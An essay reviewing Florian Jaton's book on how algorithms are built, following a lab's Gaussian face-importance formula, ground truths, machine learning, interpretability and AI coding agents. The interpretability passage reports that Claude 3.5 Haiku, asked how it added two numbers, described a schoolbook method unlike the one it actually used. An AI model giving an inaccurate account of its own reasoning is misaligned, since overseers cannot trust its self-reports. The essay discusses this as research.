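Next the group took logarithms to base 10. The values of *s* ran from 0.0003 to 0.75 and *n* from 1 to 98, and logarithms put them on similar scales. Nobody had to defend this step, because logarithms have been settled mathematics since John Napier introduced them in 1614. *Modeling the Importance of Faces in Natural Images* (Jin, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015), the laboratory's paper on the model, gives the reason as "better illustration". But the logarithms stayed in the final formula, so a choice that made the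 graph readable also limited the kinds of curve the group could find.

For the third translation they dropped the names of the pictures. That left 266 faces, each with three numbers, and no record of which faces had competed for attention in the same picture. For the fourth they plotted the faces in a three-dimensional graph, with log *s* and log *n* along the bottom and ψ as the height. The points formed a hump. BJ said that once they had the plot, he was sure it was a Gaussian, the bell shape familiar from statistics. When Jaton protested that they had juggled the data in the first place, BJ agreed and said "otherwise you have nothing to model."

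In the last translation, Matlab fitted a smooth Gaussian surface to the points. It reported an R² of 0.8567, which means that the surface accounts for about 86 percent of the variation in ψ. (The instructions that Jaton prints for these two steps can't be quite what the group ran. The one for the graph would draw a flat plot, and the one for the surface leaves out ψ altogether.) The surface has this formula:

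```
ψ ≈ exp( −(log s − μ1)² / (2σ1²) − (log n − μ2)² / (2σ2²) )

μ1 = −1.172    σ1 = 0.9701
μ2 = 0.4308    σ2 = 0.7799
```

Here exp means the number *e* raised to the power in the brackets. The two values of μ (mu) locate the top of the hump, and the two values of σ (sigma) are its widths. Undoing the logarithms puts the top at a face size of 6.7 percent of the picture and a count of 2.7 faces, the point that Jin and colleagues marked in their slides.

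Take the face on the right of the first picture, where *s* is 0.008 and *n* is 3. Log *s* is −2.097, which is 0.925 below μ1. Squaring that and dividing by 2σ1², or 1.882, gives 0.4545. Log *n* is 0.477, very near μ2, and adds only 0.0018. The formula therefore gives exp(−0.456), or about 0.63. These are the results Jaton prints for the three faces:

| Face | *s* | *n* | ψ from the workers | ψ from the formula |
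|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.065 | 3 | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| Middle | 0.014 | 3 | 0.857 | 0.779 |
| Right | 0.008 | 3 | 0.714 | 0.633 |

The formula predicts that about fourteen, eleven and nine of the fourteen workers would mark these faces, but thirteen, twelve and ten did.

The group then turned the formula into a single line of Matlab, almost symbol for symbol. They wrote the logarithm as `log10`, marked each square with `^2` and put in the numbers, such as 1.882 for 2σ1² and 1.216 for 2σ2². They put this line in a short loop that ran through all 266 faces. DF had needed many attempts to turn his plan into a program. Jaton suggests a reason why the formula was easier, which he calls "quite wild" but which seems sensible. Logarithms, squares and exponentials are so common among programmers that the language already has a symbol or a name for each, whereas DF had to work out for himself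 how to add up rectangles.

### The importance of a lone face

The formula partly contradicts what the group assumed when they collected the pictures. GY had said that faces lose importance when there are many of them. Under the formula, a face that covers 6.5 percent of a picture scores 0.86 alone and 0.998 with two others. The score falls only when there are more than two or three faces. Size also lowers the score only past a certain point. A lone face that fills three-quarters of the picture, as the largest face in the data does, scores only 0.48.

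Jin and colleagues attribute the low score of very large faces to people looking at the eyes or mouth instead. Workers drew rectangles around those parts, and these did not count as rectangles around the face. Workers also sometimes drew a rectangle around a whole body, which didn't count either. This may be why lone faces score lower than faces in small groups, since workers who saw only one person might well have outlined the whole body. If so, the formula describes how people draw rectangles as well as what they find important, and a different rule for counting rectangles would have produced different parameters.

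Jaton describes in detail how expectations about the formula influenced the ground truth, but he doesn't examine how this counting rule influenced the formula. Doing so would have supported his argument that algorithms depend on their ground truths.

The published paper preserves much of this history, including the plots, the counting rule and the reason for the logarithms. It reports that the pictures cover a large range of sizes and numbers of faces, but not that BJ had asked for extra pictures to widen the range.

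### Why does the formula fit?

If somebody had shuffled the 266 values of ψ at random, all five translations could still have been repeated. Matlab could still have drawn a graph and fitted a Gaussian to it, but the surface would have fitted very badly. So the translations explain how faces came to have a form that a Gaussian could describe, but to explain why this Gaussian described them well, we have to look at how people label pictures.

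Jaton argues that mathematics strengthens other sciences because it is "flat", meaning that mathematicians work with marks on paper that are easy to move, compare and combine. This explains why a graph is more convenient than a dish of cells. But it doesn't explain why a Gaussian can fit a hump in the data and a straight line can't, since both are equally flat.

Jaton's best reply comes from his own examples in the flat and not-so-flat laboratories. He borrows Bruno Latour's principle that whatever resists trials is real. Guillemin could not make the graph rise, and Hamilton could not make his extra term vanish. Lynch's researchers made the brain measurable, but the surviving fibers could still have turned out not to move. On this reading, translation lets people be surprised, and a good fit is a result they might have failed to get from the data. Jaton can add that he set out to show how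 anybody could get from photographs to a Gaussian at all, not to explain the fit. He is right that most of the work came before the last step, which he calls a "tiny gap".

I think this reply succeeds, but it conflicts with another of Jaton's claims. He follows Latour in comparing nature to a constitutional monarch, who reads out the government's speech only after the election is over. On this view, people can say that nature contained somatostatin once the dispute about it has ended, but they can't use nature to explain how it ended. Yet the graphs showed a drop before Guillemin believed that the peptide lowered growth hormone, and that drop is why he came to believe it. If resistance explains anything, what the peptide does to cells is part of the explanation for the agreement.

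### Does it hold for new pictures?

A good fit to 266 faces doesn't show that the formula works on others, because the parameters were fitted in Matlab to those same faces. After fitting the surface, Jin and colleagues rescaled it so that its highest point became 1. Jaton mentions this in a caption but doesn't count it as a translation. The R² of 0.8567 seems to describe the surface before rescaling, and if the rescaling changed its height, the printed formula fits the workers' answers less well.

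Jaton prints both values of ψ for eight faces. The formula is off by 0.07 on average, and guessing 0.84 for every face would be off by 0.09. Eight faces are far too few to judge the formula by, and his simplified tables may not reproduce the data exactly. The two values he gives for the second picture, 0.916 and 0.818, can't both be shares of one small group of workers.

When the group first submitted the work, in 2014, all three reviewers objected that the group had tested its algorithm only on its own ground truth. BJ told Jaton that existing ground truths were no use, since most had fewer than ten pictures with faces and typically showed something like a bird or a car in the center. Jaton adds that older algorithms would certainly have outperformed the new one on the ground truths they came from. He concludes that algorithms from different ground truths can't be ranked against each other,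 only described as different. This is too strong, because someone who needs to find faces in holiday photographs can test both algorithms on those.

Jin and colleagues again used their own pictures, and 632 of the 800 contained faces. Their numbers don't match the book's. They had about thirty people label each picture, and they say the 152 pictures used to fit the formula were separate from the 800, while Jaton puts them all in one ground truth. But both accounts keep the test pictures separate from those used for fitting.

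The complete algorithm, which combined the formula with a measure of color contrast, beat eight others, but that could be mainly because it looked for faces, which three of the eight did not. A more informative comparison involved two of the rival algorithms that already used a face detector but treated all faces as equally important. Both improved when Jin and colleagues replaced that feature with their graded map of faces and retrained them, though some of the improvement may have come from the way the new map outlined faces. The tests also evaluated each picture's map as a whole, not the error in ψ for individual faces, and included no other curve in place of the Gaussian. They are decent evidence that grading faces by size and number helps, but much weaker evidence for this particular formula.

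## What does this account add to explaining machine behavior?

Jaton hopes to help people arguing about the effects of algorithms by studying what causes those effects. He told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon that a large critical literature on algorithms already existed by 2013, but that it mostly treated them as "abstract and floating entities", which are hard to act against.

Someone who asks what caused a machine's behavior may want to know what inside it produced a particular output, or why people built it to produce outputs of that kind. Jaton doesn't draw this distinction, but his work is much more useful for answering the second question than the first.

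### Two questions about one pixel

Suppose PROG, the program that counts how many workers' rectangles contain each pixel, marks a pixel 6. The answer to the first question is that six rectangles contain the pixel and the code adds one for each. Anyone with the script and the table of rectangles can check this without knowing who DF was or what he wrote in Jaton's notebook.

Suppose the pixel shows a patch of sky next to a bird's head. The patch can get a 6 even if none of the six workers thought the sky stood out, because Jaton asked them to draw rectangles, and a rectangle around a bird includes some sky. He wanted to know how far people agreed about a picture, and rectangles were probably good enough for that. If the workers had traced outlines, the same patch would have scored 0. Someone who looked only for a fault in the code would never find the reason for the 6, because the code has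 no fault.

Jaton acknowledges that he leaves out what happens to algorithms once people are using them. One of his examples is a driving algorithm that NASA introduced in 2017 to protect the wheels of its Curiosity rover from sharp stones on Mars. If the rover lost a piece of equipment, its balance would change and engineers would have to adjust the algorithm's parameters. We would then need to know about the adjustment as well as the original design to explain how the rover drove.

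### What people leave to the computer

DF wrote every step of PROG himself, but the group used Matlab to work out the four numbers in the face formula. Jaton uses this contrast to ask what machine learning is. In machine learning methods, a computer fits the relationship between inputs and outputs from examples.

According to Matlab's documentation, the software fits a Gaussian by nonlinear least squares. If f(s, n) is the formula's estimate for a face of size *s* in a picture with *n* faces, the computer looks for the four parameters that make this total as small as possible:

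```
E = sum over all faces of ( ψ − f(s, n) )²
```

At the minimum, the partial derivative of E with respect to each parameter is zero. That gives four equations, which the computer can solve approximately by improving a first guess step by step.

By then, people had already chosen the data, including which properties of a face to measure. They had chosen the form of the model by naming a Gaussian in the instruction. By using Matlab's standard method, they had also accepted squared error as the measure of how badly the model fit. That last choice can affect the result more than it seems to. Suppose we want one number to stand for three answers, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Minimizing the sum of the squared errors gives their mean, about 0.63, but minimizing the sum of the distances gives their median, 0.8.

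When Jaton suggested to GY and BJ that this was machine learning, they disagreed. GY said they had seen that it was a Gaussian anyway, whereas in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of simple units, "you first have no idea about the function". Jaton therefore compares the formula with the network AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used AlexNet to win an image-recognition contest by a large margin in 2012.

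| | Face formula | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 266 faces labeled by online workers | photographs from ImageNet, also labeled by online workers |
| Form of the model | a Gaussian in two variables | five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones |
| Measure of error | squared difference from the workers' answers | penalty for giving the right label a low probability |
| Numbers the computer fitted | 4 | about 60 million |

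People made the first three choices in both cases. But nobody wrote down which arrangements of pixels count as a photograph of a snake. That relationship is spread over sixty million numbers, which the computer adjusted little by little to reduce the error. The group could at least see the hump in their data before they fitted anything.

Jaton tentatively proposes that machine learning automates formulating to varying degrees. The more of this work people delegate to existing algorithms, the harder it becomes to inspect how the result came about. He adds that the automation may require more labeling and more programming. For example, Fei-Fei Li's team needed two and a half years to build a version of ImageNet with 3.2 million labeled pictures, and Krizhevsky had to get a demanding network to run on two graphics processors.

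The claim about delegation is convincing, but the claim about cost rests on two projects with very different tasks. With almost any method, recognizing many kinds of object would take more labels than grading faces. Other teams could also reuse ImageNet, which spread its cost over many models. Jaton didn't observe a deep learning project, and he admits relying here on the kind of polished published account he warns against elsewhere.

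Language models are a harder case for Jaton, since they learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. He could fairly reply that somebody still selects the text, and that developers also train the models on people's judgments of the models' replies. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff 2026), a paper for a machine learning conference, cites a well-known case in which researchers used forty contractors to align a version of GPT-3. The researchers warned that the contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model.

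### Looking inside the trained model

Jaton told Gershon he wanted to document causes "from the inside", but he meant inside the laboratory. Interpretability researchers look inside the trained model instead. They record what happens in a network as it processes an input, try to work out what its parts respond to, and then change a part to see whether the output changes.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. An ethnographer could have watched the developers without learning about the two paths, because none of them had decided that the model should add this way.

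Interpretability has the opposite limit. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset on mushrooms, with labels taken from a field guide. The dataset's makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones these were. If a network trained on this dataset classified a harmless mushroom as poisonous, a researcher might find out exactly which features led to that answer. But nothing in the network would show that some of the mushrooms labeled poisonous in its training data were of unknown edibility.

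This limit would remain even if researchers could read every network perfectly. Anyone can read the face formula, which has only four fitted numbers. It probably overrates small faces in crowds because the group's list left out the faces that no worker had marked, but no one could discover that omission from the formula alone.

However, a history of the data doesn't prove that a particular decision changed a model's behavior. To show this for the mushrooms, somebody would have to recover the third class from the field guide, train a second network and compare it with the first. Högberg and colleagues recommend such comparisons, with several ground truths for the same problem. People could then test Jaton's claim that we get the algorithms of our ground truths.

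One of their examples comes close to such a test. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into fourteen types of terrain, and it got 74 percent right. They then relabeled the same pixels with five broader types, and a new model got 92 percent. Some of that improvement came from having fewer types to tell apart. The higher score also doesn't mean the second ground truth is better, because people choosing a landing site may need a distinction that it drops.

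Högberg and colleagues take their definition of ground-truthing from Jaton. They answer the objection that more data would solve the problem by pointing out that a larger dataset still depends on somebody's choices. But more varied data can make a particular choice matter less. Their paper shows that machine learning researchers can use Jaton's work on ground truths, but it doesn't test his accounts of programming and formulating.

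### When AI agents write the code

Jaton watched people write code, and AI agents now do much of that work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

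Much of Jaton's description probably still applies to coding agents, which can also run a program, read the error message, print some values and change a line. An agent's traces may even be easier to study than DF's, since DF deleted his markers and an agent's software can log everything. Jaton says that programmers find faults by comparing traces, and this could be true of agents too.

Jaton's theory of thinking applies less well to machines. He says that thinking depends on a living body and on what a person cares about. If an agent without a living body can find a faulty line by printing values, then either debugging doesn't require one, or the agent is doing something different that leaves similar traces. A defender of Jaton could point to the scenario, the result that guides the programmer. DF rejected the white shape on his screen because he knew what the counts were for. An agent might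 also reject it if somebody had described their purpose well enough, but a person would still have had to want the counts.

The Anthropic team's remark about mental models refers to knowing how the whole program fits together, which is a more ordinary idea than the mental models that psychologists attribute to programmers and that Jaton distrusts. DF knew all of his twenty lines. It is less clear who would notice a wrong result in a program that nobody knows as a whole. Human or automatic reviewers may catch it, but InfoQ is reporting a company's description of its own work. Somebody would have to sit with such a team, as Jaton sat with DF, to find out whether its members still trace faults themselves or mostly approve repairs.

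### Does the book help people contest algorithms?

At the end of the book, Jaton calls it an "insurgent document". He borrows from the philosopher Antonio Negri the idea that people who challenge an established order also bring a vision of another one. Jaton challenges the habit of treating algorithms as powerful mysteries, and offers his three activities as an alternative, which he invites other researchers to amend. He acknowledges the mismatch between a small report that began as a doctoral thesis and a growing industry, and says that the investigation probably "promised more than it delivered".

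Reviewers disagree about the value of such small findings. The Next Web (2022) praised the book for finding the "small but important details" that go into creating algorithms. Emma Stamm, in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, credited Jaton with asking directly where algorithms come from, which researchers rarely do. A blog review, *Reading :: The Constitution of Algorithms* (2022), recommended the opening chapter but found the insights of the case studies "small and incremental". The reviewer thought these insights mainly applied to a new activity what Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar had already shown in *Laboratory Life*, their classic study of a biology laboratory.

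The best reply is that the small details let readers disagree with Jaton. He printed DF's code at every step, so we can see that his explanation of the error is probably wrong. A summary would have hidden this. But this defends how he reported his findings more than their novelty.

Jaton (2022), in *Matters of Social Epistemology*, agrees with almost everything in Stamm's review and takes up its comparison between algorithms and books. Both are collections of inscriptions, he says, but algorithms also process the inscriptions they receive and produce new ones, which other algorithms can use. He suggests that this may be a difference "of intensity, rather than nature". The difference matters more than he suggests for explaining machine behavior. A book does nothing until somebody reads it, so nobody needs to ask what inside it produced an output, as they do with an algorithm.

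Alexandre's criticism is more serious. He thinks Jaton succeeds in showing how people build an algorithm, but that the case is peripheral and doesn't explain how Amazon, Facebook, Google or Netflix steer behavior internationally. He points out that most algorithms never have that kind of power and that people soon forget them. In Jaton's defense, AlexNet also came from academic researchers who used an academic ground truth, and companies later adopted its methods. Alexandre himself notes that the Lab had close ties with large technology companies through internships and recruitment. So a university laboratory is a reasonable place to study how methods begin, though not how a company uses them on its customers.

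In his interview with Gershon, Jaton says that a lot has to happen before the number of likes on a tweet can be compared with the relevance of its content, and that we get used to making this connection without noticing it. A study of a platform might start with this connection, in which likes would stand in for relevance much as overlapping rectangles stood in for agreement. But a researcher would need access to the company to learn why it relies on such a number.

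The book also describes only one side of the disputes it is meant to help with. Some of the computer scientists shared Jaton's doubts about the public debate, and he told Gershon that they saw his study as a chance to present themselves more realistically. We learn much more about their concerns than about what the online workers thought they were being paid to do. Jaton acknowledges that other people's needs may conflict with the designers', and he calls for studies of on-demand labor.

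Finally, Alexandre objects that Jaton says nothing about how democratic criticism of algorithms would work. He asks whether the members of an assembly of algorithms would be elected or appointed, who would set its agenda, and how it would avoid being run by technical experts. He says Jaton owes his readers a second volume.

Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, return to the politics of algorithms. They link the difficulty of governing algorithms to their standard definition as problem-solving methods, which gives people little to act on. In their subtitle, they call for further inquiries, whereas Alexandre asked who would decide what to do with the results. Still, people need to know that a choice exists before they can dispute it. Someone who knows how the mushroom dataset was made can ask for the third class to be restored, which is much more specific than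 complaining that the classifier is opaque.
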